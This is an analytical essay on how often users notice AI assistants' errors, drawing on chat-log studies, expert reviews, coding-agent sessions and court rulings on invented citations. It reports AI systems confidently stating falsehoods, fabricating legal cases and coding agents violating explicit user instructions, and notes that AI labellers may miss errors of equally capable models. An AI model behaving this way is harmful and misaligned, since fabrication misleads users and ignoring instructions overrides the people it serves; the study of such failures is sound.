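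The search results improved people's judgement. If they had only made people more suspicious, ratings of correct answers would have fallen too, but those ratings stayed the same or rose. About nine in ten searches turned up at least one correct answer. For these questions, then, participants mostly lacked information and could use it once they had it.

The size of the benefit outside the laboratory is less clear. The researchers told one group to search and put the results in front of another, whereas an ordinary user has to decide to look. The questions were also the kind that Google answers well. A search on whether an employee should accept a particular settlement offer would be much less conclusive.

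Nahar and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoyed thinking hard. Those who enjoyed it more gave lower ratings to the very false answers. They did no better on the slightly false ones, but were more confident in all their ratings. Willingness to think evidently helps users notice glaring errors, but noticing subtle ones may require knowledge they can't get by thinking.

### Users who have never noticed an error

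The survey by Ryser and colleagues also asked whether people had ever encountered a hallucination. Of the 187 users, 68% said yes, 18% said no, and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure users said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", which is also true of everyone who answered no.

Some of the 18% may have received very few wrong answers, perhaps because they only asked the AI to shorten their own texts. Others may have received many and missed them all. If a user notices each wrong answer independently with probability d, the chance that she notices none of n wrong answers is (1 − d)ⁿ. For ten wrong answers, that chance is 25% at the 13% detection rate from the medical experiment, and about one in 10,000 at a detection rate of 60%. Because some users are better at noticing errors than others, long runs of missed errors are more common than an average detection rate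 would suggest.

This survey probably understates the problem among the general public. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of participants already knew what a hallucination was. At least two participants seem to have lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example.

### What experts miss

The evidence so far is consistent with the simple view that experts notice errors that novices miss. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested ten scientists and engineers, with between 10 and 45 years of research experience, under conditions that should have suited them. Each chose three papers they had written and composed twelve questions about them. An AI system built on Mixtral, a fairly small open model, answered the questions from the text of the papers.

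Each expert then spent two hours reviewing the answers. They first commented on whatever seemed wrong, and afterwards went through the answers again with a checklist of error types that the researchers had drawn up with other scientists.

Without the checklist, all ten experts found at least one answer that misinterpreted a paper. Eight found wrong details, and eight found answers that missed a paper's main point. Their knowledge clearly helped. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system said that such an optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. An expert pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name suggests.

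But only one of the ten experts noticed fabricated citation details, such as false author names, dates or page numbers, and only because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight experts found such details according to the study's tally, although its text identifies only five. Either way, most of the experts who found these errors with the checklist had missed them without it.

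The checklist showed the experts where to look, but they learned nothing new about their own papers between the two passes. When they read freely, they apparently compared the scientific claims with what they knew and accepted the references without checking them. They were already looking for misinterpretations, and the checklist did not increase the number of experts who found them.

These numbers show how many experts found at least one error of a given type, so someone who found one misinterpretation and missed four others counts as having noticed. They can't be read as detection rates, because nobody established how many errors the answers contained. The second pass also gave the experts more time, and a checklist can produce false alarms as well as hits, but the study did not measure false alarms. Still, the experts knew their task was to find faults and had two hours to do it. People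 at work have less time and other things to do, so they probably miss more.

Programmers had shown a similar weakness earlier. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues reported that participants overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions 39% of the time. The version of ChatGPT they tested is long obsolete, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

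Even contradictions within an answer can escape careful readers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their own research team evaluate answers from four chatbots. One question asked for help with a trip to Japan, possible only in mid-May, to see the cherry blossom. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, recommended three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. A reader could notice this without knowing anything about Japan, but the evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this sort. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor.

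The academics who evaluated the answers were trying to be careful, but they also raised what signal detection theory calls false alarms. They sometimes marked down answers that were factually correct and had credible sources, and one complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief.

However, it isn't always obvious what counts as a miss. In a later round, the researchers asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly stated that the charter did not exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the list. Oliveira and colleagues treat it as misleading speculation, but an evaluator could reasonably have thought that correcting the false premise was what mattered. The study had three evaluators and gave no detection rates, so it is best read as a set of examples.

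### Competence has to be used

None of these experiments directly compares experts and novices on the same errors. In the medical experiment, lay people accepted the inaccurate answers 87% of the time, but the physicians' ratings defined which answers were inaccurate, so the physicians as a group could not miss any. The study of scientists had no novices.

An earlier stage of the work by Martin-Boyle and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. Two scientists and a specialist in language models labelled the strengths and faults of the same 68 answers. Of the 49 labels they used, 20 were shared by the scientists and the specialist, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist. In one case the specialist noted that an answer lacked crucial detail, while the scientist also saw that it put the tests in the wrong order. Domain competence and technical knowledge of AI seem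 to help people notice different faults. But only three people took part, and the specialist worked from the scientists' written comments, which made the overlap larger than it would otherwise have been.

A proper test would plant known errors among correct answers and give the same set to experts and novices without warning either group. Until someone reports results from such a test, the size of the expert advantage is a matter of judgement. Experts very likely have some advantage, since the scientists caught substantive errors that an outsider could hardly have caught, and the lay readers of medical advice missed most of the inaccurate answers.

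But the advantage depends on how many answers experts examine closely. In the invented example from the previous section, the expert noticed 48% of errors and the beginner 6%. If the expert is in a hurry and closely examines only 10% of answers instead of 60%, she notices only 8% of errors and loses nearly all of her advantage, even though she knows as much as before.

Even when an expert examines an answer, she won't examine every part equally. She may be very likely to notice a misstated result but very unlikely to notice a fabricated page number in the same answer. Reports from experts should therefore over-represent the kinds of error that experts habitually look for, as well as the subjects they know.

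## Noticed and unnoticed failures in chat logs

The people in these experiments knew they were supposed to judge the answers. Ordinary users aren't told to do this, and public chat logs record what they do when an assistant gets something wrong. In an example from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT told a student that the mean of some scores was 11. The student replied, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. If the student had copied down the 11 and moved on, the exchange would have looked ordinary to a reader of the log.

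In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure visible if the user reacts to it in the conversation and invisible if the user gives no overt reaction. They counted both kinds there and in *A paradox of AI fluency*. Their counts are good evidence that most errors draw no complaint in the chat. They are weaker evidence of how many errors go unnoticed, and provide very little evidence about whether noticing an error depends on the user's knowledge of the subject.

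### One hundred thousand conversations

Potts and Sudhof took their conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT chats that researchers began collecting in April 2023. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models separately read each conversation and marked signals, such as a factual error, a misread request or a correction by the user. A final model then used these signals to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

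Of 100,000 conversations, 63% contained a failure. Among those, 79% had only invisible failures, which drew no reaction from the user, 12% had only visible ones, which the user objected to, and 9% had both. Out of every 100 conversations, about 50 went wrong without any reaction, and in about 13 the user objected to something. A company that searched its logs for complaints would find roughly one in five of the failed conversations.

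Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. In the "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it, as the warfarin patient did. In the "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. In "the drift", the conversation moves away from what the user wanted, and in "the walkaway", the user stops writing before getting a proper answer. The other four are loops in which the assistant repeats itself, unacknowledged contradictions, incomplete recoveries, and failures that fit none of the other types.

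Noticing a confidence trap usually takes knowledge of the subject, but to notice a mismatch, the user mainly has to remember what she asked for, which no expert knows better than she does. She will often have to point out the mismatch herself, though. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, which analysed logs from WildChat, Bing Chat and a third dataset, found that AI models were a third as likely to start a clarification as people were when talking to each other.

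### Why software stands out

Visible failure was most strongly associated with software development. The measure of association compares how often a type of failure occurs in a domain with how often it would occur there if type and domain were unrelated, so a domain doesn't score highly merely because the assistant fails often in it. This is an improvement on the satisfaction ratios from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which mixed the error rate with the detection rate. But the measure can exaggerate small differences, and the contrast between domains is weaker in the plain percentages.

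Potts and Sudhof suggest that software is easy to verify and that the users who ask about it are mostly experts who can spot mistakes and are inclined to object. This explanation is plausible, but it combines verifiability, domain competence and readiness to object, and the data can't show how much each contributes. Conversations about code may also run longer, which would give users more opportunities to complain.

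Many complaints about coding don't require much knowledge of code either. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as chat. They counted only failures that developers pushed back on. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of these, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and written faulty code in 18% (a failure could have more than one label). A developer who said "don't ask me to confirm" can tell when the agent asks anyway, whether or not she understands the program.

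### Silence after a wrong answer

Users may notice some invisible failures. The instructions to the labelling model define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, and a user can catch a failure without reacting to it in the chat. Someone who sees that an answer is useless may close the window and search the web instead. The walkaway type probably includes many such cases.

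If we count an objection in the chat as a report, the basic formula gives the share of errors that users object to as d × r, where d is the share they notice and r is the share of noticed errors they object to. If the logs show objections to 20% of errors, users could have noticed 20% and objected every time, or noticed 80% and objected to a quarter of those.

Short conversations increase the share of failures that are invisible in the logs. In 63% of conversations, the user sends one message and gets one answer, which leaves no room for a reaction. Among longer conversations that failed, the invisible share was 50% instead of 79%.

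A rough calculation shows how much the short conversations contribute. Suppose that every failure in a one-turn conversation counts as invisible, and let m be the share of failing conversations that were longer. Then

0.79 = (1 − m) + 0.5 × m

which gives m = 0.42. One-turn conversations therefore supplied about 58% of all the failing conversations and nearly three-quarters of the invisible ones. In most of the cases that make up the headline figure, nobody could have observed a reaction.

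Objections make conversations longer, so conversations with objections are over-represented among the longer ones, and the 50% can't be treated as the corrected figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each get one wrong answer. Of the 60 who don't notice, 10 ask a follow-up question and the rest leave. Of the 40 who notice, 20 object and 20 leave. Failures would then be invisible in 80% of all the conversations and in 33% of the 30 that continued, while the true share of unnoticed errors is 60%.

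The 79% is still the relevant number for anyone who counts in-chat complaints, because the count excludes errors that users noticed but didn't mention as well as errors they never noticed. It is not a valid measure of how often users notice errors.

### Can AI models recognise the errors?

The result also depends on the models that did the labelling. In an earlier version of the paper, a single model labelled the conversations, and Potts and Sudhof counted a failure only when that model judged that the user's goal had not been met. In that version, 18% of 168,563 conversations failed, compared with 63% in the current version. The fluency study used the current labelling method on a sample that extends to July 2025, and about 33% of the conversations in its main analysis failed. Better models and the removal of some unusual prompts may explain part of the difference between 63% and 33%. None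 of these percentages is a dependable estimate of the error rate e.

The invisible share looks steadier, at 78% in the earlier version and 79% in the current one. But some of that stability is automatic, because nearly two-thirds of the conversations in both versions had a single turn, and failures in those are bound to be invisible whatever the labeller's standards.

Potts and Sudhof report how well the labels agreed using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI and 0.49 for whether the AI had made a factual error. Labellers evidently find it harder to tell that an answer was wrong than that a user objected, and users have much the same difficulty.

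Labellers can miss failures or see ones that aren't there. Tang and colleagues ran into the second problem with coding sessions. Their first AI pass flagged 29,896 failures, and a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. One recurring mistake was flagging behaviour as bad when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Tang and colleagues rejected these cases because they had defined a failure by the developer's reaction. The WildChat study could have counted the same cases as invisible failures. Some would be real failures that the developer had missed, but in others nothing was wrong.

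A labeller may also miss errors, particularly in subjects where answers are hard to check. It can use the user's objection as a clue, so it is most likely to miss the errors that the user also missed. Suppose users object to ten out of 100 errors in medical answers. If the labeller finds all ten but only half of the other 90, it finds 55 errors, and the visible share appears to be 18% instead of 10%. The gap in visible share between medicine and software would then look smaller than it is.

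But code could suffer from the same problem. A model that reads a transcript without running the program may detect a crash only if the user pastes in the error message. That would exaggerate the visible share of software failures. Statistical corrections for an imperfect labeller exist, but they need a sample from each domain that experts have checked, and experts miss failures too.

Some human checking supports the finding that users let errors pass. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations. Most contained no factual claims, since people had asked for recommendations or discussed their feelings, politics or morals. Of the 12 answers that did make factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author, and two concerned health. Users were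 not always aware of the errors, and in two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Twelve answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that unnoticed errors are not just an artefact of AI labelling.

### Other counts of users' reactions

Independent studies of feedback in WildChat disagree widely about how often users react. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly test and compare models. In the 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Later messages were often negative, and praise was rare.

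*WildFeedback* (2024) reports a far lower figure from the same source. GPT-4 searched 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8%. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by about 2.5 to one.

Much of this gap probably comes from what each study counted. Liu and colleagues counted messages that rephrase a request or ask for something missing, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user may be pointing out a fault, or she may have thought of the labels only when she saw the plot. The visible share of failures can be large or small depending on how a study treats such messages.

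Automatic labelling probably accounts for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, look for feedback in conversations they had labelled themselves. It found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Potts and Sudhof used much stronger models, which should have missed fewer reactions, but any missed reaction would have caused a visible failure to be counted as invisible.

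Praise is also scarce in chat logs. If satisfied users usually say nothing, someone reading a log cannot tell whether a silent user was satisfied with a correct answer or a wrong one.

Users object much more often in coding logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with current coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. This fits the finding that failures in software are unusually visible. But the figure is a share of turns rather than of failures, so it can't be compared with the 12% from WildChat. The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, and such early adopters may be more demanding than most users.

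### Newer models and old conversations

The WildChat answers came from models that are now obsolete. In the earlier version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 read about a thousand of the failed conversations. It judged that in 94% of them the problem would probably persist with a more capable model, mainly because assistants tend to answer when they should ask what the user means.

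The current version tests the earlier judgement directly with a re-run on newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original answers to under 10%. If 94% of the failures had persisted, the rate would have been about 39%, so that judgement now looks far too pessimistic.

The test can't show how the detection rate has changed, because the users in the logs were replying to the old answers and never saw the new ones. Users would notice the same share of the remaining errors as before if the newer models removed glaring and subtle errors in equal proportion, but a smaller share if the models removed mostly glaring ones.

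Some of the fall in failures may also be due to labellers missing errors. Potts and Sudhof point out that models well ahead of GPT-4 can judge its answers well, but anyone monitoring the newest models loses that advantage. A labeller that is no more capable than the model it judges may share its misconceptions and so miss its errors. The fall from 41.7% to below 10% is probably too large for missed errors to explain all of it, but the true rate could be higher than the labels suggest.

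### The 13-fold difference between users

In the fluency study, Potts and Sudhof asked whether a user's skill in working with an assistant affects what goes wrong and whether the user reacts. They sampled 1,000 English-language WildChat conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, about 27,000 in all. They reused labels from the other study for the conversations up to October 2023, so the two studies are not fully independent.

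Potts and Sudhof excluded two groups of conversations from their main analysis because they would have distorted the results. More than 4,000 conversations used versions of a single viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and about 1,650 apparently came from a bot in a group chat for an online game. Removing them left 20,969 conversations.

An AI model rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. The most fluent users had *more* failures, and they reacted to far more of them:

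| | Least fluent | Most fluent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% | 2.7 |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% | 4.9 |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 2.9% | 37.8% | 13 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Visible failures were about 13 times as common in the most fluent users' conversations because failures were 2.7 times as common and a failure was 4.9 times as likely to be visible. In the basic formula, the 2.7 is a difference in e and the 4.9 is a difference in d × r. Someone who had only the complaints would conclude that the assistant failed fluent users 13 times as often, when by the labellers' count it failed them 2.7 times as often.

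The most fluent users had more failures in total but fewer invisible ones, in which the conversation ended with none of its problems pointed out. Invisible failures made up 85.6% of failures for the least fluent users and 22.1% for the most fluent, or about 21 and 14 per 100 conversations.

### Harder tasks fail more and show it less

Fluent users had more failures largely because they attempted more complex tasks. On a five-point scale of complexity, the most fluent users' tasks averaged 3.1 and the least fluent users' tasks averaged 1.5. To separate the effects of fluency and complexity, Potts and Sudhof fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others are held constant. Both regressions allowed for differences between domains.

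A regression coefficient b means that one more unit of a factor multiplies the odds by e^b, where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the error rate. The multipliers were as follows:

| One unit more of | Odds of success | Odds that a failure is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (four levels) | × 1.12 | × 2.00 |
| Task complexity (1 to 5) | × 0.60 | × 0.63 |
| Conversation length (turns) | × 0.79 | × 1.14 |

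When complexity and length are held constant, greater fluency is associated with slightly more success, so the higher failure rate of fluent users doesn't mean that fluency is harmful. Each step up in fluency also doubles the odds that a failure will be visible. The number of fluent behaviours in the conversation, which was also included in both regressions, had no significant effect.

More complex tasks are more likely to fail, and their failures are less likely to draw a reaction. If a failure has a 50% chance of being visible, raising the complexity by one point lowers that chance to about 39%. Complaints therefore under-represent failures on complex tasks.

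This could be an effect on r rather than d, since a user deep in a complicated task might fix a mistake without mentioning it. But mistakes in the labelling may well have made the effect look too small. If labellers struggle to find errors in complex answers unless the user points them out, the errors they missed will be mainly invisible ones.

### What the fluency rating already contains

The fluency rating supports weaker conclusions than the complexity rating because it was based partly on the behaviour it was meant to explain. The AI model that assigned it looked for 17 kinds of fluent behaviour and seven kinds of non-fluent behaviour. Repeatedly refining the assistant's work was highly characteristic of the most fluent users, and passively accepting answers was the clearest sign of minimal or low fluency.

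Suppose two equally skilled people receive the same wrong answer, and only one objects. The objection makes the failure visible, and the person who objects is also likely to get a higher fluency rating than the one who doesn't. Fluency and visibility would then be linked even if the two people differed in nothing else. The regressions don't remove this problem, because the overall rating still reflects what the user did after the error.

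The same thing could inflate the factor of 2.7. When an assistant gets everything right at the first attempt, the user has nothing to correct and less chance to look fluent. Conversations rated highly for fluency will therefore contain more failures than the users' skill or ambition alone would produce.

A cleaner test would rate fluency from the user's opening message, before the assistant has answered, or from the same user's other conversations. Until someone runs that test, the 13-fold difference is between conversations in which users were more or less active. We don't know how much of it would remain if more skilled people were compared with less skilled ones.

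### Fluency is not domain competence

Potts and Sudhof did not assess what users knew about the subject, and even a perfect measure of AI fluency would not measure that knowledge. A pharmacist who has never used an AI assistant would reject the warfarin answer at once, while a programmer who uses one all day might ask "Are you sure?", get a confident yes, and take the tablets.

In signal detection terms, domain competence improves a reader's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, whereas a habit of questioning answers may only lower her threshold for objecting. To distinguish the two in a log, we would need to know how often fluent users complained about answers that were right. The failure labels don't record this because they have no category for mistaken objections.

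The 50 conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* include both justified and mistaken objections. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the AI until they caught it making something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed factually correct answers as propaganda. A count of complaints would not distinguish between these two objections.

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure domain competence in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the user's expertise from the user's messages and the assistant's expertise from its replies. It classed 64% of users as novices and 7% as proficient or expert.

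Estimated satisfaction was lower when the user knew more than the assistant, and it became negative once the gap reached one level. The gap correlated moderately with lower satisfaction on complex tasks (r = −0.29) and hardly at all on simple ones (r = −0.04). Detection bias would produce this pattern, because someone who knows more than the assistant can see more of what is wrong with its answers.

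But Palta and colleagues did not count errors, and an expert may also be annoyed by a correct answer that is too elementary. Their findings have the same circularity as the fluency ratings, because a user who writes a detailed technical correction shows expertise and dissatisfaction in the same message. A pharmacist who types "warfarin and ibuprofen?" shows neither, so the 64% may include quite a few people who knew more than they showed.

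Baumann and colleagues also checked the coding logs in a way that didn't rely on user complaints or an AI model's opinion. They ran a security scanner on the code changes that developers committed (saved to the project). Code from sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines had about 3.2 times as many new security flaws per line as code that the developer and the agent wrote together. Yet developers kept more of the agent's code in those sessions, 65% compared with 56%.

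Baumann and colleagues can't say whether developers accepted more because the agent did better work in other respects or because the developers looked less closely. The two groups of sessions probably also involved different tasks. But the developers did commit the flawed code, so even in the domain where failures are most visible, users seem to let through errors that don't stop a program from running.

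## How reports mislead about domains and groups of users

In chat logs, failures in coding are more visible than failures in other subjects. A difference like that can cause the domain with fewer errors to produce more reports. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations about coding and a million about medical advice. It errs in 5% of the coding conversations, and users notice 60% of those errors. It errs in 10% of the medical conversations, and users notice 5% of those errors. If users report 2% of the errors they notice in either domain, they will file 600 reports about coding and 100 about medical advice, even though the assistant made twice as many medical errors.

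| | Coding | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors that users notice | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports | 600 | 100 |

Reports make coding look six times worse than medical advice, when it has half as many errors. The ratio of the two counts is the product of the ratios of e, d and r:

600 / 100 = (0.05 / 0.10) × (0.6 / 0.05) × (0.02 / 0.02) = 0.5 × 12 × 1 = 6

Users are 12 times as likely to notice a coding error as a medical one, so the assistant would have to err more than 12 times as often in medicine before medicine looked worse in the reports. At a coding error rate of 5%, the medical error rate would have to be above 60%.

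Mistaken complaints reduce the ratio of coding complaints to medical ones but leave the two domains in the wrong order. If users also object to 1% of correct answers and report 2% of those objections, coding gets another 190 complaints and medicine another 180. Coding then looks 2.8 times worse than medicine instead of six times worse. A higher rate of mistaken objections would lower the ratio further, but medicine would never overtake coding as long as that rate is the same in both domains.

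### Invented citations in court filings

AI assistants sometimes make up court cases, and people sometimes cite those cases in court filings. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI.

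On 12 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal-data company that analysed a copy. People who represented themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the worldwide figure for licensed lawyers had passed 800 by mid-November.

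Invented citations are easier to discover than most errors. Anyone can look up a citation, and the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool for this that draws on more than 18 million citations. The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to check, because an invented case discredits the argument that depends on it. If the judge then writes about the invented case, the ruling is usually public and Charlotin can add it to his list. The patient who asked about warfarin has no opponent with a reason to check the chatbot's answer.

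In several of the cases Charlotin summarizes, the opponent found the problem. In *Dukuray v. Experian*, the defendants told the court about three invented cases in the plaintiff's brief. In a Wisconsin appeal, a credit union pointed out that the cases a self-represented borrower cited did not exist. She replied with eight new cases, and the court couldn't find four of those either. Judges also find invented citations, as one did in an Israeli property dispute when the party names did not match the case numbers.

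But opposing lawyers don't check everything. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support minor, uncontroversial points, and that checking them costs the client money. A lawyer who finds a suspicious citation also has to rule out a typing error before she accuses anyone. In a New York appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing, and one judge asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the errors.

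### How many rulings are there?

Even when the errors are in public rulings, counts of them differ. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 US cases. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of US law, attach warnings to rulings that discuss hallucinated citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 of these warnings on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

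The differences are larger in some other countries. Charlotin's list had 74 Australian cases and 59 British ones in June, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A separate research database contains 295 Australian cases, partly because it includes filings that cite real but irrelevant law, its compilers write in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 entries by October. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes them as a mixture of confirmed, suspected and disputed errors.

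These counts include only errors that someone caught. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 US cases by the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 to get one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the real number is almost certainly higher. Another weakness is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI.

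A direct test gives a very different impression. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, each the free default in its day, and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong in the most obvious ways, by citing a case that doesn't exist or attaching the wrong name to a real one. If each citation independently had that chance of being wrong, a document with ten citations would contain at least one such error about half the time (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ = 0.49).

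Half is probably too high for ordinary filings, because wrong citations may cluster in a few documents and the requests imitated filings that had already got people into trouble. But even a tenth of that would be about 2,000 times Clio's rate. Some of the gap arises because most filings involve no AI. The rest must come from users who delete the invented cases before they file and from courts and opponents who never look them up. We can't tell from the count of rulings how much each contributes.

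### A count of errors that users missed

Court rulings on AI-invented cases complicate the claim that failure reports over-represent errors users were competent to detect. Most users who cited these cases could have found the error, since looking up a case takes a minute or two. A lawyer is trained to do it and is responsible for what she signs. But if she looks up the invented case, she deletes it, and no court hears about it. The error reaches Charlotin's database of such rulings only if she misses it and someone else finds it.

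Let c be the probability that an opponent or judge finds an invented citation that the user has filed, and that a ruling then discusses it. The probability that an invented citation ends up in a ruling is

(1 − d) × c

where d is still the user's detection rate. A higher d *lowers* this probability, whereas it raises the probability of a thumbs-down. The same errors can therefore produce opposite pictures in the two sources. In this invented example, lawyers and self-represented litigants each receive 1,000 made-up citations:

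| | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the user notices (d) | 80% | 20% |
| Citations the user notices and deletes | 800 | 200 |
| Thumbs-down clicks, at 5% of those noticed | 40 | 10 |
| Citations the user files | 200 | 800 |
| Citations in rulings, with c at 50% | 100 | 400 |

The assistant gave lawyers and litigants the same number of made-up citations. But someone who counted clicks would think that it served lawyers four times as badly, and someone who counted rulings would think the reverse.

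The low d for litigants is plausible. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say self-represented litigants are the least equipped to detect an invented citation, because they lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that an AI can make up a case. But knowing the law isn't enough to detect one. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, thought Google's Bard was a kind of search engine and passed three cases it had invented to his own attorney, who filed them. Another of Cohen's lawyers found the mistake and told the court.

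The real split of 885 to 587 doesn't show which group receives more errors, or even which group misses a larger share of them. The split also depends on how many filings each group makes, and people without lawyers are filing more. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that US federal courts received 62% more cases from self-represented people outside prison in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two Californian counties.

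The value of c probably also differs between the groups. A tenant who sues a large landlord will usually face lawyers with a Westlaw subscription, who can check the citations in her brief in bulk. If two neighbours without lawyers sue each other over a fence, neither is likely to check the other's citations, and only the judge or a clerk might notice an error. Lee attributes 64% of his British entries to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers, but rightly warns that such figures don't show how the two groups' error rates compare.

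The same caution applies to comparisons between lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in October 2025 and found that 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may use unreliable tools more often, or large firms may receive just as many invented cases but catch them because a junior lawyer or librarian checks every citation before filing.

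Rulings also can't show which AI product errs most. Vaquill AI found that the database listed no specific tool for about four-fifths of the 587 US lawyer cases. ChatGPT was the most common tool in the rest, but it is also the most popular assistant, and a lawyer explaining herself to a judge may name it because the judge will have heard of it.

### Legal errors that a search won't find

The database also gives a distorted picture of what goes wrong in AI legal work. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented citations are the easiest of these to find, whereas someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

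In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a self-represented man correctly identified a real case but described its holding as the opposite of what the court decided. *When The Robot Lies* (2026), a commentary on the ruling by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that errors like this survive a cursory check.

The true mix of errors depends on how much harder misdescribed cases are to find than invented ones. If opponents and judges are twice as likely to catch an invented case as a misdescribed one, the 53% and 26% figures imply that the two errors are about equally common in filings. If they are five times as likely, misdescribed cases outnumber invented ones by about 2.5 to one. We can't determine from the analysis which is closer to the truth.

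Liu, Stammbach and Henderson provide some evidence that misdescriptions are hard to detect even with careful checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked GPT-5, which had access to legal databases, to find them. It reliably found cases that did not exist and cases with the wrong name, but it missed 17% of the misrepresented cases and nearly half of the wrong page references. The system also found several citation errors in briefs filed in state supreme courts before language models existed. Those errors had apparently gone unnoticed for years, even though opposing parties had every reason to look for them.

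Bad arguments are even harder to find. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes made needless concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch these errors. The client may lose and assume her case was weak. Even if a judge noticed a needless concession, it would not qualify for Charlotin's database because it isn't a hallucination.

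### What people complain about in health-app reviews

Several people read a court filing, but usually only the user reads a health chatbot's answer. If users can't judge the medical content, their public complaints will probably be mostly about something other than medical errors.

Hassan, Yener and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 reviews of 59 healthcare chatbot apps in *AI Healthcare Chatbots as Information Infrastructure*. They found three recurring kinds of problem: lack of access or unreliable service, apps that were unpleasant to use or interacted poorly, and trouble with billing and customer support. The most negative experiences involved privacy and security.

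The main complaints are about things a user can judge without medical knowledge, such as being charged twice or an app that won't open. Wrong medical advice isn't one of the three categories, but some complaints about "interaction quality" may be about bad answers, so we can't conclude that reviewers never mention medical errors.

Suppose 1% of sessions fail at the login screen and 10% give a wrong medical answer. Every affected user notices a login failure, but users notice only 5% of the wrong answers, which is 0.5% of sessions. Login failures would then generate twice as many potential complaints, although wrong answers are ten times as common.

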